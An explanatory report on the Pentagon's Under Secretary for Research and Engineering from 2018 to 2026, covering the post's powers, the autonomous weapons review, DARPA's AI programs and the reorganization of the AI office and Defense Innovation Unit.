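# The Pentagon's Under Secretaries for Research and Engineering and Their AI Priorities, 2018–2026

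## What can the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering decide about AI?

The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering is the chief technology officer of the United States Department of Defense. The President nominates a civilian to the post, and the Senate confirms the nominee. The under secretary reports to the Secretary of Defense and oversees the department's research, its early prototypes and the agencies that do its most speculative work. The official abbreviation is USD(R&E), or USW(R&E) since a September 2025 executive order gave the department the secondary name "Department of War". The post has existed in its present form since February 2018, and its three Senate-confirmed holders have been Michael Griffin, Heidi Shyu and Emil Michael.

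The under secretary can declare which technologies matter most, supervise the agencies that develop them, and block certain autonomous weapons before development starts. But the Army, Navy and Air Force run most of the programs that supply troops with AI and decide what to buy.

### How Congress made the post

Until 2018, the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition, Technology, and Logistics was responsible for both developing and buying weapons. Congress split the job between two new posts in section 901 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2017, an annual defense policy law. According to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the act dates from 23 December 2016 and the old post was repealed on 1 February 2018. Section 133a of title 10 creates the post for research and engineering, and section 133b creates the post for acquisition and sustainment, which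 covers production, purchasing and upkeep.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on the post (2024, updated February 2026) traces the split to a fear that the American military was losing its technological lead. Much of the new technology, including AI, was coming from companies that had never worked for the Pentagon. An earlier Under Secretary for Research and Engineering had existed from 1977 to 1986, and the Senate Armed Services Committee wanted that office's mission restored and quick, cheap failures tolerated. The Obama administration opposed the change, warning of "dysfunctional partitions" between research, engineering, procurement and sustainment. Other critics expected it to widen the "valley of death", the Pentagon's name for the gap between a working prototype and a weapon that troops have. The legislators who negotiated the final bill conceded the risk but said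 good leadership could manage it.

The objection is stronger for AI than for most equipment. A model needs retraining and retesting long after delivery, so the work keeps moving between research and acquisition, which Congress assigned to separate offices.

| Holder | Dates | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Ellen Lord (acting) | 1–15 February 2018 | Last head of the undivided acquisition office |
| Michael Griffin | 19 February 2018 – 10 July 2020 | Aerospace engineer; NASA administrator, 2005–2009 |
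| Michael Kratsios (acting) | 10 July 2020 – 20 January 2021 | U.S. chief technology officer at the White House, a job he kept |
| Terry Emmert (acting) | 20 January – 24 July 2021 | Pentagon research official; Barbara McQuiston also performed the duties in 2021 |
| Heidi Shyu | 25 July 2021 – 20 January 2025 | Engineer; former Raytheon executive and Army acquisition chief |
| James Mazol (acting) | 20 January – 20 May 2025 | Former Senate committee aide |
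| Emil Michael | 20 May 2025 – present | Lawyer by training; former chief business officer of Uber |

By law the under secretary must have an extensive background in technology, science or engineering and must have managed complex or advanced technological programs. Officers of the regular forces must wait seven years after leaving active duty to be appointed.

### Priorities, agencies and approvals

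Section 133a begins by giving the under secretary such powers "as the Secretary may prescribe", and that qualification applies to the rest of the section. A Secretary of Defense can therefore enlarge or shrink the job by memo, as Pete Hegseth did in January 2026 when he made the under secretary the department's only chief technology officer.

For most of the post's life, the statute listed three duties: serving as chief technology officer, serving as the Secretary's principal adviser on research and technology, and making policy for and supervising defense research, technology development, prototyping, experiments and developmental testing, which engineers do while a design can still change. Congress added two more on 18 December 2025. The U.S. Code's *Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering* now also allows the under secretary to build prototypes and try them in the field,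 and to direct the secretaries of the military departments on matters within the post's responsibility. *Fostering Innovation & Technology*, a House Armed Services Committee summary of the act that made these additions, describes the second as a power to give the services direction on research, development, testing and evaluation. The acquisition under secretary had held a power to direct from the beginning, but the statute gave Griffin and Shyu no equivalent.

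Setting priorities is the under secretary's broadest power but also the least binding. The post's charter, Department of Defense Directive 5137.02, assigns it 45 functions, including defining the department's modernization priorities. The best-known result is the official list of critical technology areas, which had 14 entries under Shyu and has six under Michael, among them "applied artificial intelligence". In *Science and Technology Posture*, his written testimony to a House subcommittee, Michael (2026) asserted that the six areas "mandate how the Department allocates its investments, talent and leadership". This overstates his legal authority. In its print of the fiscal 2027 defense bill, the House Armed Services Committee proposed to grant the under secretary "budget certification authority" and to have that official issue standards for adequate spending on science and technology across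 the department. These powers would be unnecessary if the priority list already bound the services' budgets.

Supervision gives the under secretary a firmer hold, because the directors of several agencies report to the post. The Missile Defense Agency is one. Hegseth, in the Department of War's *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage* (2026), gave six others the following missions:

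- The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds high-risk research, both to surprise adversaries and to avoid being surprised by them.
- The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) brings commercial products into military use and is the main contact for companies outside the traditional defense industry.
- The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) provides AI and data infrastructure to the whole department. It absorbed the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) of 2018, and since November 2026 its name has been the Super Intelligence Office.
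- The Strategic Capabilities Office finds disruptive uses for existing systems and near-term technology, mostly in secret.
- The Test Resource Management Center looks after test resources and develops test technology.
- The Office of Strategic Capital steers private investment toward critical technologies, largely through loans.

Of these offices, the DIU and the CDAO matter most for buying and deploying AI. The DIU reported to the under secretary from 2018 until April 2023, when it began reporting directly to the Secretary of Defense. Hegseth's memo returned it to the under secretary in January 2026. The CDAO did not report to the under secretary before 2025. Griffin and Shyu set AI priorities without having authority over the Pentagon's central AI office.

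The power to review and approve is the narrowest. Under the charter, the research under secretary advises the acquisition under secretary on whether a weapon should enter development, pass its next milestone or go into production. This advice can influence the decision, but it is not formal approval. The research under secretary gives formal approval mainly in the review of autonomous weapons.

The services' own programs fall outside these powers. Section 133b of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* gives even the acquisition under secretary only "advisory authority" over a service program when that service's acquisition executive is the milestone decision authority, the official who decides whether the program may move to its next phase. Congress first wrote "supervisory" but changed the word before the section took effect. This limit applies only to the acquisition post. The research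 under secretary's new power to direct the services has no such exception, but it covers only research, prototyping and the other matters in section 133a, which do not include production or purchasing. Hegseth's memo refers to a single chief technology officer but keeps the same boundary, stating that "program offices own the last mile".

Responsibility for fielding drones and other unmanned systems is shifting. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported that Hegseth had ordered the creation of a direct reporting portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. In the fall he proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described guidance for the command from the leaders of Project Agincourt. The project's chief executive is Owen West, whom Michael had introduced to Congress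 in May as director of the DIU. An official from one of the under secretary's agencies is thus helping to plan the command, which gives the under secretary a kind of influence that no statute describes.

### The review of autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012. The current version dates from 25 January 2023, according to *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. That version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

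1. Officials establish whether the weapon needs senior review at all. A semi-autonomous weapon, which attacks only targets that a person has selected, is exempt so long as it has no mode in which it works autonomously. Also exempt are human-supervised defenses that shoot down incoming missiles and similar threats to bases, crewed vessels and vehicles, or deployed drones. A further exemption covers autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. Other autonomous weapons need the review.

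2. Before formal development, three officials must approve: the Under Secretary for Policy, the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. They consider whether the design leaves commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", whether the weapon will keep to the time and area its operator intended, and whether the plans for testing are sound. Lawyers make a preliminary review.

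3. The sponsoring service or agency then builds and tests the weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on lethal autonomous weapons notes that the tests must cover software as well as hardware, and that the controls must be "readily understandable to trained operators".

4. Before fielding, the policy under secretary and the vice chairman must approve again. The third signature now belongs to the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment. The reviewers look for completed tests, trained operators and a final legal review.

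The research under secretary therefore signs only at the first gate, and can stop a weapon there, while stopping it costs less. If a weapon passes on paper and then performs badly in trials, the under secretary can intervene only through the post's general supervision of developmental testing. In the 2012 version, the old acquisition under secretary signed at both gates, but the 2018 split of that post eventually divided the signing role between its two successors.

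It is hard to establish how often anyone has used this power. The deputy secretary can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need", Breaking Defense reported, and a Pentagon spokesperson told the outlet in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Either no program had combined enough autonomy with enough lethality, or the department had waived the review for those that did. After the 2023 revision, DefenseScoop repeatedly asked how the department was carrying out the new reviews but learned little, as its headline indicates. On that evidence, the signature is a real legal power, but there is no public record of a refusal.

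The directive is due for replacement. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, gave the Secretary of Defense 90 days to issue an update and ordered a review every year. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected to the pace and asked Hegseth in a letter how the department would limit the risks to American and allied forces if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced human judgment over the use of force (Gallego, 2026). DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) made the letter public.

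Analysts disagree about how much to rewrite, and the answer affects how many programs would go to the under secretary. CSIS, a Washington research institute, would treat the whole software-driven kill chain, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system, which could bring in software that no single missile or drone contains. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tighter definitions instead. Its best point concerns weapons that can already operate with full autonomy but that the services field as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone", since in practice a change of orders could change such a weapon's category.

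Just Security still described the update as pending in late July. The deadline passed on 3 September 2026 and no replacement is publicly known, so the 2023 procedure remains the latest public version. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported on a Senate bill that would require reports to Congress on incidents and write some of the directive's testing rules into law, so that a Secretary could not change those rules without Congress.

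### DARPA

DARPA has the longest record in AI of any organization the under secretary oversees, and it operates with some independence. The Secretary of Defense appoints its director without a Senate vote, and the director reports to the under secretary. The director draws up the agency's budget, the under secretary reviews it, the Secretary settles it within the department's request, and Congress appropriates the money. Since January 2026 the under secretary must also review DARPA's strategy and portfolio every year. In the memo that requires this review, Hegseth also promises "operational independence" for the agencies that do the work.

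Most of DARPA's independence lies with its program managers. The agency employs about a hundred of them, usually for three to five years. A manager proposes a program and has to persuade the agency's leadership to fund it. Once it starts, the manager picks the competing teams, sets their tests and drops the ones that fall behind. The under secretary can press DARPA to do more AI work without choosing the algorithms or contractors.

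DARPA's AI Next campaign is an example of this arrangement. The agency announced it in September 2018, about seven months into Griffin's tenure, as an investment of more than $2 billion over several years in new and existing programs. DARPA described a "third wave" of AI that was meant to adapt to context and explain its conclusions, after a first wave that followed rules experts wrote by hand and a second that learned statistical patterns from data. The campaign's aims included making AI more reliable and more resistant to attack.

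One such program was Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), which began in 2019. Its program manager, Hava Siegelmann, started from the known problem that an attacker can make a vision system misidentify what it sees by slightly altering an image or sticking a printed patch on a real object. Researchers had built a separate defense for each attack, and attackers then changed the attack. GARD funded some teams to study why models are vulnerable and others to build defenses against whole classes of attack. Separate evaluators built a shared test bed so that teams could not test their defenses only against attacks they had chosen themselves. DARPA released the testing tools to the public in 2021, and by 2024 it was handing the results to the CDAO. That office did not yet report to the under secretary, so the research had to leave Shyu's organization before it could protect a military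 system.

Other programs outlasted the under secretary who started them. DARPA launched Air Combat Evolution under Griffin. In August 2020, when Kratsios was acting under secretary, the program pitted AI pilots against each other in simulated dogfights, and the winner then beat a human F-16 pilot five to nothing. In 2023, under Shyu, AI flew a modified F-16 against a crewed one in the air, with safety pilots aboard. The AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help, also began under Shyu and ended in August 2025 under Michael. The finalists' systems found 54 planted vulnerabilities and patched 43 of them.

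The autonomy work that Michael highlighted for Congress in May 2026 was RACER (Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency), a DARPA program that aims to make ground vehicles drive themselves off-road as fast as a person would. Without the lanes and maps that a road car can rely on, the software has to use cameras and laser sensors to distinguish tall grass, which the vehicle can drive through, from rocks, which it can't, and replan the route quickly enough to keep the vehicle moving. Field experiments began in 2022 with small buggies, and DARPA later added a tracked vehicle of about 12 tons to test whether the same software would work on a very different machine. Michael told the subcommittee that DARPA had since worked with Army units to show how robots could take over some of the most dangerous battlefield tasks.

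The Army decides whether its soldiers will use such a vehicle in war. Michael can favor the technology in his priorities, supervise the agency that developed it and, since December 2025, direct the Army on related research and prototypes. If the Army wanted to arm the vehicle and let it choose its own targets, it would need approval from Michael and two other officials before development began. Approval to field the armed vehicle would require the signature of his counterpart in acquisition.

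## What did Griffin and Shyu do about AI from 2018 to 2025?

Michael Griffin and Heidi Shyu both put AI on the official list of priority technologies and funded work to make it more reliable. Neither ran the Pentagon's central AI office. Griffin's first priority was hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. Shyu named no top priority among the 14 technologies on her list.

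### Griffin's priorities

Within weeks of taking office, Griffin told a conference in March 2018, "There has to be a first, and hypersonics is my first," according to Defense News' *Hypersonics 'highest technical priority' for Pentagon R&D head* (2018). He explained why at a House hearing in April, transcribed in the House Armed Services Committee's *Promoting DOD's Culture of Innovation* (2019). He said China had a fairly mature system for striking targets thousands of kilometers away with conventional warheads, and that American defenses would not detect such a weapon until it was within several hundred kilometers, which left little time to respond and put aircraft carriers at risk. Laser weapons were his next concern.

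The other witness was Eric Schmidt, a former chairman of Google who then led the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers. Schmidt put AI first, but Griffin did not. The next day, Griffin told senators that AI was "critical" but that he did not want to get "overly occupied with the new shiny object" (Senate Armed Services Committee transcript, *Accelerating New Technologies to Meet Emerging Threats*, 2020). *DoD Official Highlights Value of Artificial Intelligence to Future Warfare* (Broadway, 2018) quoted him calling AI "an infant" that might still bring real advantages, which the United States could not leave to its rivals.

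The budget followed his preference for hypersonics. In *Statement of Michael D Griffin* (2019), he told Congress that the department wanted $2.6 billion for hypersonics in fiscal 2020 and would nearly double its five-year spending on them, from $6 billion to $11.2 billion. For AI, he singled out DARPA's AI Next campaign, at $2 billion over several years. This comparison understates AI spending, because Griffin gave no department-wide total and other offices had their own AI budgets. The fiscal 2019 request for Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone video, was more than $93 million, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Pentagon official says America must join an arms race in weaponry*.

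In his 2019 testimony, Griffin named ten priorities, with hypersonics first, autonomy fourth and AI ninth. The order after hypersonics probably means little, since he took the priorities from the National Defense Strategy and discussed AI fourth in the pages that followed. Each priority had an assistant director who managed its portfolio across the department, and only the assistant director for AI reported directly to Griffin and his deputy.

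By March 2020 the department had 11 priorities, and members of a House subcommittee asked why its science and technology request had fallen below the previous year's. Griffin answered that he had argued for growth, but that "there are no bad programs" and the department had to choose. Central Pentagon offices took a 4 percent cut, while the Army's science budget grew by 6 percent. When a member invited him to tell the public about his work, Griffin began with satellites, hypersonics and microelectronics (House Armed Services Committee, *Reviewing Department of Defense Science and Technology Strategy, Policy, and Programs*, 2021).

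One of Griffin's two main arguments on autonomy, both practical, concerned drone swarms. A small swarm had attacked a Russian air base in Syria in January 2018. That April, Griffin told an audience he doubted that weapons under human direction could stop 103 drones, and asked whether they could stop 1,000. His argument leads toward defenses that react faster than a person can, though he did not propose taking people out of the decision to fire. He added that there might be an AI arms race, "but we are not yet in it".

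His other argument was about supply trucks. Griffin told the senators that 52 percent of casualties in theater came from delivering food, fuel and other supplies. A driverless truck could do some of that work with fairly simple software, since it would not have to deal with pedestrians and road signs. He expected the Army to have self-driving vehicles in war zones before Americans had self-driving cars on their streets. Instead, driverless taxis were carrying the public in Phoenix by late 2020, while DARPA was still demonstrating its off-road software with Army units in 2026.

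### The AI office goes elsewhere

In April 2018 Griffin expected to oversee the Pentagon's new AI center, which Schmidt's board had recommended and Secretary of Defense Jim Mattis had agreed to. Griffin told the House committee that the center "comes under my area" and that his staff were working that week on who should lead it and where it should be. Someone had told him that the department had 592 AI-related projects, a number he could not verify, and he wanted to bring some focus to them.

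On 27 June the department put the center, the JAIC, under the Chief Information Officer, who is responsible for the Pentagon's networks and computing. The JAIC was to coordinate AI projects costing more than $15 million a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). It was also to start work on shared problems, such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance and helping with disaster relief.

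Those tasks are the most likely explanation for the choice. They called for applying existing methods to the department's own data, and Schmidt had warned the House committee that much of this data was not stored anywhere programmers could use it. Fixing that was a job for whoever ran the computers, not for Griffin's organization, which existed to invent and prototype. Still, the decision left Griffin, who ranked AI among the priorities, without control of the JAIC, which coordinated the largest AI projects. His agencies could only work alongside it, and he told Congress in 2019 that DARPA and the DIU were doing so.

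Shyu did not get control of the office either. On 8 December 2021, less than five months into Shyu's term, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks ordered the creation of the CDAO as the JAIC's successor and had it report directly to Hicks. The new office also took charge of the Defense Digital Service, a small team of software specialists, and began directing the work of the department's chief data officer. A senior official told Federal News Network that the three groups had been operating "as if the others don't exist", so they did not coordinate their work or notice where it overlapped. The official added that private companies also avoid putting their chief information officers in charge of data and AI.

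The CDAO began work on 1 February 2022, when a memo made it responsible for the department's strategy and policy on data, analytics and AI. On the same day, Shyu issued her own technology strategy, with AI as one of its 14 areas. She was in charge of AI research, but Hicks's office decided how the department as a whole would use the results.

### The Defense Innovation Unit comes and goes

The DIU was a small office during its five years under the research post. Griffin testified in 2019 that its budget request was $164 million, less than a twentieth of DARPA's. He expanded its role by adding a network that helped commercialize technology from military laboratories, and Congress gave it a program for hardware start-ups.

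The Congressional Research Service reported that senior defense officials later said the arrangement had "impeded" the DIU's influence. Griffin's account of his job suggests why. The DIU could find a commercial drone or AI program and pay for a trial, but a military service then had to buy it, and Griffin could only try to persuade the services. He told the House committee that his "broad and sweeping powers" were powers "to offer advice". He could not direct money or programs. He gave the example of a four-star general who wanted to buy some drones and let the troops work out how to defeat a swarm. Griffin agreed with the idea, but neither man could direct money to it.

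In April 2023 Secretary of Defense Lloyd Austin had the DIU report directly to him. Congress put the change into law in section 913 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2024, which required the unit's director to report to the Secretary "without intervening authority". For the rest of her term Shyu oversaw DARPA but not the two offices most concerned with getting commercial AI into use.

### Shyu's 14 areas

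Shyu set out her list in the Department of Defense's six-page memo *USD(R&E) Technology Vision for an Era of Competition* (2022). She sorted the technologies by how the department should get them.

| Group | Critical technology areas |
|---|---|
| Seed areas of emerging opportunity | Biotechnology; quantum science; future wireless networks; advanced materials |
| Effective adoption areas, where commercial activity is already strong | Trusted AI and autonomy; software and advanced computing; microelectronics; interfaces between people and machines; integrated networks; space technology; renewable energy |
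| Defense-specific areas | Hypersonics; lasers and other directed-energy weapons; combined sensing and cyber |

Shyu combined AI and autonomy, which had been separate entries on Griffin's list, into one. She grouped the new entry with commercial technologies to adopt, which matters more than the merger. She wrote that the department should spend its development money on things only the military needs and "quickly adopt" the best commercial technology with military uses. Under that rule, companies would lead in AI, and the Pentagon would adopt what they made and check that it worked.

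Critics usually say that a list of 14 priorities doesn't prioritize anything. Emil Michael made this criticism in 2025, before he cut the number to six. *Department of Defense Narrows R&D Priorities List* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that he told an industry conference the list would become endless if every new chief technology officer added areas. The list had grown from ten areas in 2019 to 11 in 2020 and 14 in 2022. Mattis had told Griffin to do the opposite and "concentrate" research that had become "diffuse", according to Defense One's *The Pentagon's New R&D Chief Has a Mandate for Change* (2018).

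Shyu justified the longer list by saying that the technological landscape had become more varied and called for "different approaches". Quantum sensors need long-term research funding, chatbots need contracts and testing, and hypersonic missiles have no civilian market. Another argument for breadth, which Schmidt made in 2018 and Griffin endorsed, is that venture capitalists can see from an official list which fields the Pentagon will pay for. These are good reasons to sort technologies into groups, but they don't help an official decide what to cut when the budget shrinks, as Griffin's did in 2020. Griffin's list had much the same weakness, though he had at least named a top priority.

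Members of Congress had doubts about the list, and also questioned whether the research office could mature critical technologies and get them into the field quickly. A House report on the fiscal 2024 defense bill called for a review by GAO, the congressional audit agency.

### What "trusted" required

In her memo, Shyu briefly explained the word "trusted". As AI and autonomy matured, the department would concentrate on "evidence-based AI-assurance", which means collecting proof that a system works before relying on it. There was not yet an agreed way to measure how much trust a system deserved.

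In 2023 Shyu's office and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute opened the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE). Trust is "calibrated" when it matches what the system can do. An operator who trusts a target-recognition program too much will accept its mistakes, and one who trusts it too little will ignore it when it is right. According to Carnegie Mellon's *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*, the center was meant to help the department establish that AI systems were safe and reliable before people used them in critical situations.

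Kimberly Sablon, Shyu's principal director for trusted AI and autonomy, described the method in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to launch pilot focused on 'calibrated trust' in AI*. Troops would first work through problems with the system in tabletop exercises, and researchers would use the lessons to design simulations. The results would feed into common standards, so companies would know what evidence the Pentagon expected. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, by Short, Cady and colleagues, describes one part of the work, which measured trust in AI-enabled weapons among more than 80 soldiers in settings from tabletop games to mock combat.

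The center had about $20 million to start with, and Sablon hoped for more in the 2025 budget. The day before she spoke, Hicks had announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of autonomous drones and other uncrewed systems within two years. The Pentagon secured about $500 million for Replicator in 2024, according to Federal News Network. That was about 25 times what Shyu's office initially had for the center's work on how far to trust autonomous machines.

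In her memo, Shyu called trusted AI and trusted autonomous systems "imperative to dominate future conflicts" and defined autonomy as extending what robots can do while limiting the need for human interaction. She did not discuss autonomy's limits or say which decisions a person, rather than a weapon, should make. Directive 3000.09 addressed that question, and from January 2023 it required her approval before certain autonomous weapons could be developed.

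She also did not mention generative AI, since ChatGPT's release was still ten months away. The Defense Science Board's *2022 DSB Summer Study on Technology Superiority* (2023), a review of her 14 areas by outside experts, later recommended using commercial generative AI to write code quickly and support decisions. This advice fit her policy of adopting what companies had already built, but Hicks had put the CDAO in charge of the department's generative AI task force in August 2023.

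### The experimentation fund

The largest effort Shyu started was the Rapid Defense Experimentation Reserve (RDER), which began in 2021. Her staff looked for problems that several military commands and services shared, found technology that seemed nearly ready, and paid for experiments to test whether it solved those problems. A service was then supposed to buy what worked. RDER was not an AI fund, but its projects included robot boats and a system for sharing targets, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon reveals 5 more funded RDER projects, including a top Marine priority*.

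For fiscal 2023 the Pentagon requested $358 million for 32 RDER projects. Congress provided $272 million, enough for 23, and the money arrived five months into the fiscal year. Defense News' *Pentagon chief technologist argues case for rapid experimentation fund* (2024) reported that about a third of the 23 had moved to a military service by August 2024, most of them without a line in that service's budget. Senate appropriators concluded that RDER "has not resulted in accelerated fielding outcomes" and proposed moving its money elsewhere.

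That verdict came early, when the first projects had been funded for about 17 months. The services plan their budgets roughly two years ahead, so few projects could have had a budget line by then. Still, the low number points to a weakness, because Shyu could fund an experiment but could not make the Army or Navy fund what came next. Griffin had described the same difficulty in 2018.

Hicks defended RDER in public, and Shyu campaigned to save it. Shyu had asked for $450 million for fiscal 2025, well below the previous request, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon wants $450M for RDER tech experiments in fiscal 2025* (2024). After she left, the department ended RDER in its fiscal 2026 budget to remove "redundancy" and handed the main parts to the services, according to Maher's *Pentagon terminates RDER program, military services assuming responsibility in FY-25* (2025). Two weeks later, officials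 displayed several successful RDER projects in the Pentagon courtyard. One of them said the department no longer needed a separate program, according to C4ISRNET's *Pentagon officials tout rapid experimentation at courtyard showcase* (2025).

### Griffin and Shyu compared

| | Griffin | Shyu |
|---|---|---|
| Priority of AI | One of ten, later 11; hypersonics came first | One of 14, combined with autonomy; no first place |
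| Money | $2 billion over several years for AI Next; $2.6 billion requested for hypersonics in one year | About $20 million for CaTE; $272 million for RDER's first projects, not all of them AI |
| Offices | DARPA and the DIU, but not the JAIC | DARPA, and the DIU until April 2023, but not the CDAO |
| Risk | Let prototypes fail early | Experiment quickly, but collect evidence before fielding |

Griffin and Shyu differed less in their attitudes to risk than their reputations might suggest. Griffin, who had spent years building experimental hardware, told the senators that program managers avoided every small failure because the department punished them for it. He wanted to reward people who took a laser into the desert and broke it, so long as they learned something and eventually reached the goal. He also thought the Pentagon was wrong to write requirements before anyone had built a prototype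 and found out what was possible. Shyu also promised in her memo to encourage risk-taking, and RDER put Griffin's advice into practice.

Griffin and Shyu differed over what should happen between a promising prototype and its use by troops. Griffin saw delay as the main danger. Shyu also wanted speed, but her office funded work on what evidence should support an AI system. In March 2020 Representative James Langevin, the subcommittee's chairman, asked Griffin how the department could develop policy, training and doctrine for new technologies alongside the technologies themselves. Griffin agreed that it should, but said he could not answer in detail that day and would reply in writing. The committee still had no answer from him when it printed the transcript a year later.

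## What changed when the AI office and the Defense Innovation Unit were put under the post?

When Emil Michael took office in May 2025, neither the CDAO nor the DIU answered to the research post. Deputy Secretary of Defense Stephen Feinberg put the CDAO under him by memo on 14 August. That same month Michael became the DIU's acting director, which let him run the unit but did not change its place in the department. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth did not make the under secretary the DIU's supervisor until 9 January 2026, and to do so he had to work around a law that gives the unit's director a direct line to the Secretary.

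### Feinberg's memo on the AI office

Feinberg moved the CDAO, which had reported to him, under Michael's office, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg orders major shakeup in Pentagon's AI enterprise*. He gave the office "authority, direction, and control," the Pentagon's usual phrase for full command of a subordinate organization. He wanted one official to be responsible for AI from research to use by troops, and he asked Michael for monthly progress reports and three larger pieces of work.

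| Feinberg's order | Deadline | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| An AI strategy for the whole department | 60 days (13 October 2025) | Hegseth released it on 12 January 2026 |
| Proposed changes to the CDAO's charter | Three months or 120 days; accounts differ | No revised charter has come to light |
| A plan for two data systems, Advana and Maven | 120 days (12 December 2025) | Hegseth split up Advana in January 2026; in March Feinberg ordered that Maven become a permanent program |

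The strategy came out three months late. Feinberg had told Michael to deliver it but had not required him to publish it, so Feinberg may have received a version sooner.

The charter remains unresolved. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon moves AI office under R&D, raising fears it's 'demoting AI'* gave Michael's deadline as three months, and DefenseScoop gave it as 120 days. The existing charter is the Department of Defense's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024), a directive that Kathleen Hicks, Feinberg's predecessor, approved nine months before the move. The charter matters because the CDAO can make policy, do research and buy things, jobs that Breaking Defense noted are normally divided among three under secretaries, of whom Michael is only one. Without a new charter, outsiders cannot tell how far he may use the CDAO's powers over policy and purchasing, which his own post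 lacks.

Advana began in 2019 as the comptroller's attempt to combine incompatible financial records so that the Pentagon could pass an audit. The Pentagon has never passed one, but so many other offices found Advana useful that they overloaded it. Hegseth divided it into a financial system, a War Data Platform for the department's other data, and a set of shared applications, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rolls out major reforms of R&D, AI*. In September 2026 the War Data Platform received a clean opinion on its financial controls, Newsroom America reported from a department release. The opinion covers only that platform, and the department hopes for a clean audit of all its finances by 2028.

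The Maven Smart System is a larger gain for the post. Palantir's software puts data from many sensors and intelligence sources on one map, tracks targets and recommends weapons to strike them. It grew out of Project Maven, which the department split around 2022 among the CDAO, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Pentagon's intelligence under secretary. On 9 March 2026 Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, with its own budget line, by the end of September. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026) reported that a program office in the CDAO would take over the geospatial agency's role in running the system.

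Michael's office also became Maven's authorizing official, which means it accepts the security risk and permits the software to run. It may change the deadlines in Feinberg's memo if a task would interfere with getting Maven to troops, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). The same office therefore has to deliver Maven quickly and decide whether it is secure enough to use. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that the rush had probably left security flaws, but did not identify any. Northern Command and Transportation Command, which use the system, said they expected no trouble.

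Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, worried instead that making Maven a regular program might stifle it. She thought it had spread so fast because it had little formal structure. The CDAO may not keep Maven. Feinberg also told Michael to plan the next stage of a larger effort to connect the sensors and weapons of all the services, and to consider a new program office for it. That office could become Maven's permanent home.

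### Hegseth's memo on the whole system

In the January memo that made Michael the sole chief technology officer, Hegseth also replaced three bodies that had coordinated technology policy with a single CTO Action Group: the Defense Innovation Steering Group, the Defense Innovation Working Group and the CTO Council were all abolished. Michael chairs the new group and sets its agenda. Hegseth described its purpose as helping Michael make decisions, so Michael does not need its members to agree.

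Hegseth put DARPA, the DIU, the CDAO and three other organizations into one system under Michael. Michael had until 8 July 2026 to review the strategy and projects of all six, and must do so again every year. Hegseth wrote that the reviews would ensure each organization "earns its place", but he did not say what would happen to one that failed.

The memo also places some requirements on the services. Hegseth gave the secretaries of the military departments 90 days to brief Michael on how they would organize their laboratories, software teams and experimental units. From fiscal 2028, every acquisition portfolio must reserve money for adding new technology to its systems. This is a sensible response to a problem that hurt Heidi Shyu's experimentation fund, which failed partly because the services had no budget lines ready for the prototypes that worked. But Hegseth set no minimum amount, and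 the Department of War memo leaves the portfolio managers answerable to their own service's acquisition chief. Michael's group can record that the Army, for example, has reserved too little, but it cannot make the Army reserve more.

Michael now has more leverage over data. Under an order released with the memo, any part of the department that refuses the CDAO's request for data must justify the refusal to him within seven days, and he can decide the dispute or refer it to Feinberg. Hegseth also created a team in Michael's office that can waive rules that slow AI work, unless Congress wrote them, according to DefenseScoop's *'Accelerate like hell'* (2026). Michael Griffin, whose powers had been "to offer advice", had no comparable authority.

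### The limits on Michael's control

Four of the six organizations remain under Michael: DARPA, the CDAO, the Test Resource Management Center and the Office of Strategic Capital. Hegseth limited Michael's supervision of the other two, the DIU and the Strategic Capabilities Office, to "administrative, resource, and integration matters", which include budgets, planning and fitting their work to the department's strategy.

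Hegseth made Michael's supervision of the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) and the Strategic Capabilities Office subject to two laws. Section 4127 of title 10 protects the DIU director's direct access to the Secretary of Defense, which Congress wrote into law after the unit's first period under the research post. A provision in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2020 ties the Strategic Capabilities Office to the deputy secretary. Hegseth told the two directors to "coordinate" with Michael on strategy, resources and projects, which means they must consult him but do not necessarily need his permission.

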